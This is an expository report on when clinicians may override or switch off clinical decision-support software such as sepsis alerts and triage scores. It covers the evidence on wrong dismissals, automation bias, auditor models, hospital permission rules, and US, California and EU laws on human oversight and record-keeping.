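| It appeared at the wrong moment, when they opened the chart | 51% |

The survey had a response rate of 14 percent, so it may overrepresent doctors who found the alert annoying. Doctors could silence the alert for a while by documenting why the patient didn't need sepsis treatment, but the screen didn't show this, and 45 percent of respondents who knew the alert were unaware of any way to suppress it. The listed reasons included recent surgery and a suspected cause other than infection, but not the common case of a patient already under treatment.

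The TREWS users whom Henry and colleagues interviewed were more favorable, but they too followed their own judgment when they disagreed with the software. One emergency physician said it "can't help you with what it can't see," meaning the signs a doctor picks up at the bedside. Some said they might act on an alert before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported it, or if they had dismissed alerts on patients who later turned out to have sepsis. Doctors can learn from such a mistake only if they hear about it, and their shift may have ended by the time the sepsis is recognized.

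### When overriding does more good than harm

Whether clinicians are right to override the software depends on how often their judgment is correct and how much harm each kind of mistake causes, so it cannot be judged from the override rate alone.

Suppose a share *q* of overrides is right. Each right override brings a benefit *B*, such as sparing a patient unnecessary antibiotics. Each wrong one causes a harm *H*, such as delaying treatment for sepsis. The average gain per override is:

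gain = *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*

The gain is positive only if:

*q* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

The required share rises quickly as the harm grows:

| Harm of a wrong override | Overrides must be right more than |
|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a right one | 50% of the time |
| 5 times the benefit | 83% |
| 20 times the benefit | 95% |
| 50 times the benefit | 98% |

If a sepsis alert is right 20 percent of the time, and the harm of a wrong dismissal (*H*) is twenty times the benefit of a correct one (*B*), a doctor who dismisses every alert is right in 80 percent of cases, well short of the required 95 percent. For every 100 alerts, the 80 correct dismissals bring a benefit of 80*B*, but the 20 wrong ones do harm equal to 400*B*.

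At that ratio, dismissing every alert is justified only if fewer than 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, is correct. Few sepsis alerts are that inaccurate. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites positive predictive values from 5.8 to 54 percent for alerts in emergency departments. Even at 5.8 percent, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 94.2 percent of the time, just short of the 95.2 percent needed.

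A doctor who chooses which alerts to dismiss can do more good than harm, but with little room for error. Suppose she dismisses 70 of the 100 alerts and is wrong about 3 of them. The 67 correct dismissals bring a benefit of 67*B* and the 3 mistakes do 60*B* of harm, for a net gain of 7*B*. If she misses one more patient, the benefit falls to 66*B* and the harm rises to 80*B*, for a net loss of 14*B*.

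The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and the real one varies from case to case. When a patient is already on antibiotics for sepsis, closing another alert does almost no harm, so *H* is close to zero and the dismissal is nearly always justified. The harm also depends on how soon someone checks the patient again. If the nurse is wrong to close the alert on the bowel-surgery patient described earlier, looking at him again an hour later limits the delay to an hour, but he may die if nobody checks until morning.

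Dismissing a false alarm spares the patient real side effects if following the alert would mean starting strong antibiotics, but it saves only ten minutes if following it would mean a ten-minute examination. The doctor therefore needs to be much surer that the alarm is false before skipping the examination. Examining the patient first uses up those ten minutes but makes a wrong dismissal less likely.

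The same formula gives a different answer for a triage score. Suppose a score ranks one patient above another for the last ventilator, and the triage officer reverses the order. If the officer is right, the lower-ranked patient lives, and the higher-ranked patient would have died even with the ventilator. If the officer is wrong, the higher-ranked patient dies but would have lived with it. One life is at stake in each case, so *H* equals *B* and the officer needs to be right in only slightly more than half of the cases where the choice matters. This leaves out the other harms of an override, such as treating similar patients differently.

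### How many TREWS dismissals were wrong

TREWS gives a rough measure of *q*, because the researchers later used medical records to check which patients met a set of sepsis criteria. Among the patients whose alerts doctors evaluated, about 7,600 met the criteria, and doctors had confirmed 71 percent of these patients' alerts.

| | Met sepsis criteria | Did not meet them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
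| Doctor confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Doctor dismissed the alert | About 2,200 | About 15,400 | 17,599 |

By this count, doctors were right in about 87 percent of their dismissals. The dismissals did more good than harm overall if a wrong one does less than about seven times as much harm as a right one does good. At a ratio of 20, they would have done net harm.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Doctors responding to TREWS recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so they could correctly answer no about someone who became septic the next day. Some of the 2,200 patients were probably receiving antibiotics already. On the other hand, these criteria, like Sepsis-3, miss infections that nobody ever recognized, so dismissing an alert for such a patient counts as correct. The criteria also left out about half of the patients in whom doctors confirmed sepsis.

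A stricter analysis removed some of these doubts. It covered only patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and whose doctors evaluated the alert within three hours. The patients also had to have received antibiotics afterwards for at least four days, or until they died or left for hospice or another hospital. A prompt response could matter for these patients, and their doctors eventually treated a serious infection. Doctors had dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts, or 29 percent.

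Doctors were more likely to dismiss a TREWS alert wrongly when the patient was younger, lacked the main symptoms of sepsis, or was severely ill in general, which can hide sepsis among other problems. A second opinion would be most useful for these patients. Wrong dismissals were more common between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., perhaps because doctors were busier. They were less common among emergency doctors and people who had recently used TREWS.

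### Prompt confirmation and deaths from sepsis

The best-known evidence that responding to TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues at the same five hospitals. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), summarizing the study in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, report that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (plausible range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The relative reduction was 18.7 percent, which implies death rates of roughly 14 percent with prompt confirmation and 18 percent without it.

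If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients with sepsis. Earlier antibiotics are a plausible mechanism, since doctors who confirmed an alert within three hours ordered them almost two hours sooner than those who dismissed it or did not respond in time.

Mirugwe calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. This overstates the evidence, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to confirm some alerts and not others. Doctors confirm the cases they recognize, and those patients may have been more likely to survive anyway.

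An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10 percent risk of death, while another 1,000 have puzzling symptoms and a 20 percent risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80 percent of the obvious cases and 40 percent of the puzzling ones, but prompt confirmation does not affect anyone's survival.

| | Obvious cases | Puzzling cases | Deaths | Death rate |
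|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by 4.2 points even though it has no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences, which should remove much of this distortion. They could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record, or for how busy the doctor was at the time. This concern is more than theoretical, because doctors wrongly dismissed alerts more often when patients were severely ill.

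All of these patients had received an alert, so the study compared responses to TREWS and did not test whether having TREWS is better than not having it. They also all had sepsis, so every dismissal in the study was wrong by definition. The result therefore gives some idea of *H*, the harm of dismissing a correct alert, but not of the benefit of dismissing a false one.

A hospital could get stronger evidence without making doctors respond to alerts at random. For example, it could randomly choose half of the unanswered alerts, have a nurse phone the doctor about each one after an hour, and compare patients' outcomes between the two halves.

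### Following software when it is wrong

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of following software even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Several TREWS users worried about this, and one predicted that many colleagues would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and stop assessing patients themselves.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In a randomized study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to assess written descriptions of hospital patients with the help of AI predictions. Edelson and colleagues describe the results as showing that clinicians can use such support to improve care but are also likely to follow the AI when it is biased. Written cases leave out the patient at the bedside, who may give a doctor reason to doubt the prediction. They also leave out the dozens of false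 alarms that teach doctors on a ward to ignore alerts. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in daily practice.

Automation bias lowers the override rate, and screen design can too, so a low rate is not necessarily a good sign. A case study published by HIMSS (2024), a health information technology association, describes one health system's sepsis software. When a patient's sepsis risk is very high, the software displays a message that protocol requires a lactate test. The order is already selected, and one click accepts it. To refuse, the clinician must choose a button labeled "Cancelling order, disregard protocol."

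Few clinicians will want to attach those words to their own decision. The design probably produces more lactate tests and fewer overrides, but it can't make the prediction more accurate. That may be reasonable for a cheap blood test, but the same button would be harder to defend if accepting meant giving a drug with serious side effects. The health system reported that deaths among its patients with sepsis fell from 842 in 2022 to 730 in 2023, but it had also changed other parts of its sepsis care, so the fall can't be attributed to the default order.

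### A second model that hides doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, software might remove some of the bad ones before anyone sees them. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation. One model makes a prediction about a patient, and a second model, the auditor, estimates whether that prediction is likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. If so, the software hides the prediction and the clinician decides without it.

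The researchers used records from emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, the models predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or hospital stay, or need intensive care within 24 hours. At discharge, they predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days. The researchers tried three auditors, two that predicted errors and one that predicted uncertainty.

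The study simulated clinicians' responses, and no real clinician saw these predictions. The simulation started from the decisions that staff had actually made, including the urgency level from 1 to 5 that they gave each patient on arrival, and changed some of them according to two rules. First, the simulated clinician accepted a prediction only if it was more pessimistic than the original decision. Second, the simulated clinician always accepted a more pessimistic prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint, and accepted it 20 percent of the time otherwise.

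The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with the best of the three auditors in the last column:

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Clinician with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
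| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage the model was better than the clinicians, so seeing every prediction helped them most, and hiding some predictions reduced the gain. At discharge the clinicians were better than the model, and seeing every prediction made their decisions much worse because the simulated clinician accepted so many bad predictions. The auditor prevented nearly all of that damage, but the clinician with an auditor did better than the clinician alone only at Vanderbilt.

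The triage comparison may be unfair to the staff because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, a patient marked urgent may have received fast treatment that prevented the bad outcome. The staff's correct judgment would then look like a false alarm.

Auditors can also hide too many predictions. The researchers repeated the test with an artificial model that was right 95 percent of the time. At Vanderbilt's triage desk, showing all of its predictions raised the clinician's AUC from 0.772 to 0.941, but with one of the auditors the AUC stayed at 0.772.

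A hospital would therefore have to know whether its clinicians or its model perform a task better before deciding whether to install an auditor. The answer could change when the hospital updates the model or its patients change, and an auditor trained on old data might miss the new errors.

An auditor in effect overrides the model automatically and without the clinician's knowledge, so the same break-even condition applies. It saves a little time when it hides a false alarm, but may let a patient die if it hides a correct warning. A clinician who sees no warning also can't tell whether the model considers the patient safe or the auditor has hidden its prediction. Brown and colleagues add that clinicians might trust the remaining predictions too much because they assume someone has already checked them, or might ignore a tool that appears only some of the time.

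Their simulation could not test any of these reactions, because the simulated clinician followed fixed rules. They suggest a randomized trial with three groups of patients, whose clinicians would see every prediction, only those that pass the auditor, or none.

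## Who may refuse an alert or switch the system off

Clinicians can dismiss an alert only if hospital policy allows it. A doctor using TREWS, a sepsis warning system, could record that a patient didn't have sepsis and carry on working. Some hospitals instead require nurses to start a fixed procedure whenever software flags a patient for sepsis, unless a doctor agrees to skip it.

### Nurses who disagreed with a sepsis alert

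In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* reported that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurses vs. AI*, Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. Leukemia, like infection, can raise the white blood cell count.

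Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient, and Beebe needed a physician's approval to override the alert. She told the newspaper that she could face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and the patient did not have sepsis.

Hospitals describe the division of authority differently. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators, says that health-care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility" when using such software. Both descriptions could fit UC Davis, where a doctor could decline the protocol but a bedside nurse could not do so alone.

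Beebe also sat on a nursing practice commission of the California Nurses Association, according to National Nurses United, the union's national body. Her account is good evidence of how the rule felt to a nurse who had to follow it, but one case can't show how often nurses are right when they object.

A second case involved a riskier treatment than a blood test. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, objected to giving a patient fluids after a sepsis alert because the fluids could cause a dangerous overload. A physician intervened and ordered a different treatment. The database took the case from a Scientific American report, which placed it "a few years" before 2026.

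The two cases suggest that a hospital could set different rules for different steps of the same protocol. A needless blood test costs money and carries a small risk of infection. Intravenous fluids can harm a patient whose heart or kidneys can't cope with them, so there is a much stronger reason to let a nurse stop and ask.

### The case for requiring a doctor's agreement

A permission rule can protect patients from a nurse's mistakes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 sepsis alerts are correct, that a nurse and a doctor each recognize 80 percent of the false alarms but dismiss 20 percent of the correct alerts, and that their mistakes are independent.

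| Hospital policy | Correct alerts dismissed | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse decides alone | 4 | 16 |
| The nurse may dismiss only if a doctor agrees | About 1 | About 29 |
| Staff must act on every alert | 0 | 80 |

Under the permission rule, staff catch about three more patients with sepsis than when the nurse decides alone, and make about 13 more needless responses. This is worthwhile if, as assumed earlier, a wrong dismissal does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good. On the same assumption, requiring staff to act on every alert is not worthwhile, because compared with the permission rule it adds 51 needless responses and helps staff catch less than one more patient on average.

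The permission rule has the same structure as Ontario's triage rule, which required both physicians to agree before a hospital refused critical care. A needless blood test takes staff time, but extra admissions to critical care under Ontario's rule could take ventilators from other patients.

The calculation assumes that the doctor is available and judges the patient independently. The nurse would want to dismiss 68 of the 100 alerts, so she would have to call the doctor 68 times. If the doctor approves every request without thinking, the result is the same as letting the nurse decide alone. If the doctor doesn't answer, staff must in effect act on every alert.

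Discipline can also discourage a nurse from making the best choice for the patient. At a ratio of 20, dismissing an alert does more good than harm if the nurse is more than 95 percent sure that it is false. But if the hospital punishes wrong overrides and never punishes needless blood tests, a nurse who is 98 percent sure still runs a small risk of punishment by overriding, and none by following the protocol.

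### Michigan's suspension of sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan suspended the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient arrived. Nurses had reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) used scores from Michigan and three other health systems to check whether the number of alerts had risen. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and used a score threshold of 6 throughout.

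| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | Down 35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | Up 43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14 percent (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whose data looked more like sepsis. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing without the bacterial infection that most sepsis procedures assume.

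On these averages, a nurse with five patients went from about one alert every two days to one a day, a less dramatic change than the word "overalerting" suggests. But the share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more among smaller ones. The count also excludes any repeated alerts for one patient on the same day, which would have added to the interruptions.

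The nurses who complained could not switch the model off themselves. In a 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Singh and colleagues attribute the decision to switch it off to the hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which one of them chaired. Dataset shift means that a model's performance changes because its current patients differ from those whose data its developers used. A committee can look for this across the whole hospital, including among patients whose alerts an individual nurse does not see.

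### What patients lost during the suspension

When Michigan suspended the model, it stopped correct alerts along with false ones. If the model performed as it had in the university's test on pre-pandemic hospitalizations, the suspension removed a potentially useful warning for about 7 in every 100 patients with sepsis.

The true figure could have been higher or lower, because Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy during the surge. The extra alerts might have been mostly false, or they might have identified many patients who were deteriorating. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are scarce. The university did not publish its accuracy test until 2021, after the hospital had made its decision.

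A hospital can reduce alerts without stopping all of them, either by raising the threshold so that only the highest scores trigger an alert or by suspending alerts only on COVID-19 wards. But someone has to choose the new threshold or the wards, and in April 2020 nobody had much data on how the model performed in COVID-19 patients. A complete pause was faster and easier to explain to staff.

Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems must be able to assess and disable such alerts quickly. This requires people who monitor the number of alerts and have the authority to act on it. If staff have come to rely on the software to tell them whom to examine, the hospital also needs a substitute, such as scheduled checks by nurses.

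### The federal Right to Override Act

Some American lawmakers want to give clinicians a legal right to override decision-support software. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. It would apply to hospitals, other employers of health professionals and health insurers. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output of a decision-support system. It covers systems based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so a fixed sepsis rule could be included.

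The bill would require employers to let a professional promptly override an output if she judged this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil-rights law. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override the software. Each employer would set up a committee that includes any union representing the staff and has at least as many non-managers as managers. The committee would meet at least quarterly to review the employer's policies and suggest improvements, but the bill gives it no power to suspend a tool.

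An employer could not punish a professional for an override that met these conditions. Forbidden punishments would include dismissal, a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review and loss of admitting privileges. The Labor Department could impose a penalty of up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for repeat violations. A professional could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each forbidden punishment in addition to other damages.

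Under this bill, a nurse in Beebe's position could probably have declined the blood test herself, if that decision was within her scope of practice. Her hospital could still have reviewed how well the model performed, because the bill expressly allows that.

The bill could also affect triage during a shortage. Five Minnesota hospitals had planned to have the electronic health record calculate SOFA scores, and a system that turned those scores into triage priorities would probably fall under the bill's definition. A triage officer could then override a priority if she judged that "appropriate for the patient." That wording fits a sepsis alert better than a ventilator decision, where an override appropriate for one patient may deprive another of a ventilator. The attending physician would gain less, since a right to override software doesn't let her overrule the triage officer.

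The bill is still a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's AB 2575

California came closer to enacting an override right when its legislature passed AB 2575, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. The June 18 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) declared that workers providing direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment. It would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on a decision-support system's output, and allowed workers who suffered retaliation to complain to the state Labor Commissioner.

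The protection for nurses who follow an alert is easy to overlook. A hospital might punish a nurse for following a wrong alert as well as for dismissing a correct one. If a law protected only overrides, an unsure nurse would have a reason to override.

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the association's president, Sandy Reding, argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that employers wanted machines to overrule nurses and nurses to stay quiet. The argument has force even if most of the alerts a nurse objects to are correct, because a nurse who risks her job by objecting may keep quiet about a real error.

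The hospitals' coalition, which also included physicians' groups, insurers and life-sciences companies, replied that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. It argued that a worker could ignore potentially life-saving information, and that a hospital could face legal action for trying to correct the mistake through discipline or peer review. The coalition also objected to the cost for hospitals that serve poor patients and to detailed disclosure rules. Legislators had apparently removed the disclosure rules by August 28, when the bill's title, as listed in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), no longer cited the part of state law that would have contained them.

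"Unrestrained" overstates the June version, which kept each worker's duty to meet the standard of care, the skill and care of a reasonably careful professional in similar circumstances. But the words "based solely on" would have been hard to apply. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, the patient gets antibiotics six hours late, and the hospital suspends her. The hospital says it suspended her for careless treatment, while she says it was for the override. The Labor Commissioner would then have to decide whether a careful nurse would have dismissed that alert.

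Newsom's veto message gave as his reason that the commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. This objection concerns who would judge the dispute, so a future bill could meet it by having a panel of clinicians answer the medical question before the commissioner considers the employer's motive.

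### Whether a developer can blame the clinician

AB 2575 also addressed lawsuits by injured patients. Suppose software recommends a large volume of fluid for a man with failing kidneys, a nurse gives it, and he is badly hurt. He sues the nurse, the hospital and the developer. The developer could argue that the nurse's failure to override the recommendation was a superseding cause, which is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the injury and frees the defendant from liability.

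Suppose the damages are $1 million, and a jury would otherwise assign 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the nurse. If the court accepts the developer's argument, its share of the damages falls from $500,000 to nothing. Under AB 2575, nobody who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system could have used this defense. The developer could still have offered evidence about the nurse's fault, and might have persuaded the jury to lower the developer's share of the fault to 40 percent.

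The defense helps an outside developer more than a hospital, because an employer is normally liable for its nurses' negligence at work. California already prohibits a related defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nurses' union wanted AB 2575 to stop companies from scapegoating the worker who had used the tool.

Newsom's veto message did not mention this part of the bill, as Nonalgorithmic points out, so his view of it is unknown. The veto leaves the defense available, but it may not succeed often. Courts generally treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was too unusual for the defendant to foresee. A developer can easily foresee that a busy nurse will follow its software's recommendation, especially if her hospital requires her to.

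The hospital's policy also affects how much blame the nurse deserves. If she was free to refuse the alert and ignored obvious signs of kidney failure, a jury could reasonably hold her responsible. If she objected and a supervisor told her to follow the protocol, most of her blame should pass to the people who wrote and enforced the rule.

### The laws California did enact

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed two other bills on clinical software. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

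AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgment when decision-support software informs their care. It also prohibits these facilities from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed people. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents the law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call," but the law also applies to nurses.

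Legislators softened AB 1979 before passing it. The May version would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of such a system (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). That month, Farouk (2026), a lobbyist for the California Hospital Association, argued in the letter *Vote NO on AB 1979* that AI products are only tools that assist clinicians. The association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* lists it as neutral on the amended bill.

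It is unclear whether AB 1979 would forbid a rule like the one at UC Davis. A hospital could argue that the rule preserves independent judgment because a doctor may decline the protocol. A nurse could reply that she is also a licensed professional and that the law protects her judgment within her scope of practice. The answer may depend on whether a nurse may lawfully decide for herself about the disputed step, such as a blood test.

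AB 1979 also differs from AB 2575 in how it would be enforced. Under the July version of AB 1979, violations would go to the regulator responsible for the person or organization, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The law does not add a procedure for a worker whose employer punishes her for disagreeing with an alert.

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, June version | AB 1979 |
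|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Still a proposal | Newsom vetoed it | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Clinician's judgment | Employers must allow overrides that the clinician judges appropriate for the patient | State policy favors free use of professional judgment | Hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment |
| Protection against punishment | Covers many kinds of punishment, with fines and private lawsuits | Covers retaliation based solely on an override or on reliance | No specific protection |

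Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, acknowledged that keeping a person involved doesn't solve every problem. In a statement quoted by the Medical Board of California, she cited the 2023 experiment described earlier, in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they used a systematically biased AI model. The clinicians were free to disagree with the model, but they needed a way to recognize that its predictions were wrong.

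The second law, SB 503, may help a little with that. Developers must give hospitals a statement of each system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, and summaries of its training data, testing and expected outputs. Developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce biased effects on patients. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, had asked Newsom to veto it.

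Under SB 503, this information goes to the hospital, and a nurse who doubts an alert may never see it. The June version of AB 2575 would have let her request a summary of how the system produces its outputs and its known limitations. Beebe might have learned from such a summary whether anyone had tested the software on people with leukemia, though not why it flagged her patient.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had promoted in California that year. Governor Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which concerned health care. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation, welcomed the new laws but said unions still had work to do on human oversight in health care.

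### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The Act therefore covers both overriding an output for one patient and stopping the whole system.

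Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organization has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the developer and the authorities and suspend use. A European hospital in Michigan's position might therefore be required to suspend a high-risk tool. It would have to judge whether the extra alerts were endangering patients, because too many alerts alone would not be sufficient grounds.

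The Act doesn't give every nurse a personal right to refuse an output. A hospital could assign oversight to doctors and still require nurses to get their permission before refusing one. It would then have to make sure those doctors had enough time and authority to intervene, which the permission rule's benefits also depend on.

The Act probably excludes many of the triage scores that hospitals prepared for COVID-19, because its definition of AI generally leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The definition would likely cover a model that learned to predict survival from past patients, but not a spreadsheet that adds up SOFA points and assigns New York's color categories.

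These oversight duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The later date may apply to a sepsis alert on a hospital ward.

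### When the FDA regulates decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
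- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions can count as a device. The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, gave the example of a program that sounds an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. A clinician who must respond immediately may not have time to check the reasoning behind the alarm.

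The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to software that makes a single recommendation. It generally won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software used for urgent decisions may still not be exempt, because the clinician needs time to review the basis for the recommendation.

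The fourth condition is difficult for a complex model to meet. No nurse could work through the decision trees in the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the bedside. The TREWS page makes review easier by marking the most important measurements, but it doesn't fully show how the model combined them. A SOFA calculator that displays all six organ scores would meet the condition easily, even though a triage protocol may give the total score far more influence over a patient's care than any sepsis alert has.

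The FDA's test depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. A program that meets all four conditions would still be exempt if a hospital let nurses review the reasons for every recommendation but required them to get a doctor's permission before rejecting one.

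## How overrides and disagreements are recorded

An override log records what a tool recommended, who departed from it, when and why. Hospitals need one to judge whether clinicians dismiss alerts wisely, and triage teams need a similar record of who received a ventilator and who did not. In a crisis, people would write most of that triage record by hand. Alert software creates its log automatically but often leaves out the reasons for a decision.

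### What triage protocols require in writing

Under the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), an administrative member of each hospital's triage team maintains databases of patients' priority levels and of the number, type and location of scarce resources. A hospital administrator supervises the records of scores and decisions, and staff note each patient's priority group in their chart.

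A reviewer needs the supply information because a patient in the middle group might get a ventilator on Monday but not on Tuesday, even if her score stays the same.

A record that contained only the total score would not show the judgments that can go into it. In Massachusetts, the triage officer approximates the score if a laboratory result is not available in time. The officer counts no more than 2 SOFA points for creatinine if the patient is known to have chronic kidney disease. Patients receive 4 extra points for a severe underlying condition only if at least two physicians are highly confident that death is likely within a year.

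A committee hears appeals against withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment and regularly reviews whether triage is fair, effective and timely. The department encourages hospitals to include a community member who is not on staff when reviewing combined, anonymized data. For Singapore, Anantham and colleagues proposed recording the committee's ruling on an appeal in the patient's clinical record. They also proposed that the committee approve any change to the triage criteria in advance, which would help later reviewers determine which rules applied on a given day.

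ASPR TRACIE's template for hospitals covers decisions made in a hurry after a mass-casualty incident. A surgeon may discover during an operation that the patient can't survive, or would need treatment the hospital can't justify while others are waiting. The template advises the surgeon to document the decision and the name of a second physician who agreed.

The template also warns against "implicit triage", in which a clinician withholds treatment that she would normally provide but doesn't explain this to the patient or family. For example, a doctor might decide not to put an elderly man on a ventilator and tell his family that it "wouldn't help", although nobody knows his prognosis. His chart would appear to record an ordinary medical judgment, so a reviewer searching for triage decisions would miss it. Much of the informal rationing during COVID-19 would be equally hard to find.

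### Documentation and notification in Germany's annulled law

Germany's section 5c, the triage law that the Federal Constitutional Court annulled in 2025, required doctors to record disagreements too. Under the Bundestag's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2022), which created the section, the doctor responsible for treating the patient had to document:

- the circumstances on which the decision rested
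- everyone who took part or gave advice
- how each person voted, or what opinion they gave

If two specialists voted to refuse intensive care and a third voted to provide it, the record would contain all three votes. For a patient with a disability or another illness, the doctors had to consult a person with relevant expertise, and the record would also include that person's opinion.

The civil code's rules on ordinary treatment records also applied. They require doctors to write entries promptly, keep the original text readable after a correction and keep the record for ten years. Patients generally have a right to inspect it, so a family might have learned which specialist voted against their relative.

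Hospitals also had to notify the state hospital planning authority of each triage decision without delay and explain why they had too little intensive-care capacity, so that the authority could act. For example, if three hospitals in one city sent notices on the same afternoon, officials could look for beds elsewhere before a fourth had to choose between patients.

The first notice would have given the health ministry six months to commission an independent evaluation, which it had to do by the end of 2025 in any case. The evaluators would have examined whether the law protected patients from discrimination, gave doctors legal certainty and worked in practice.

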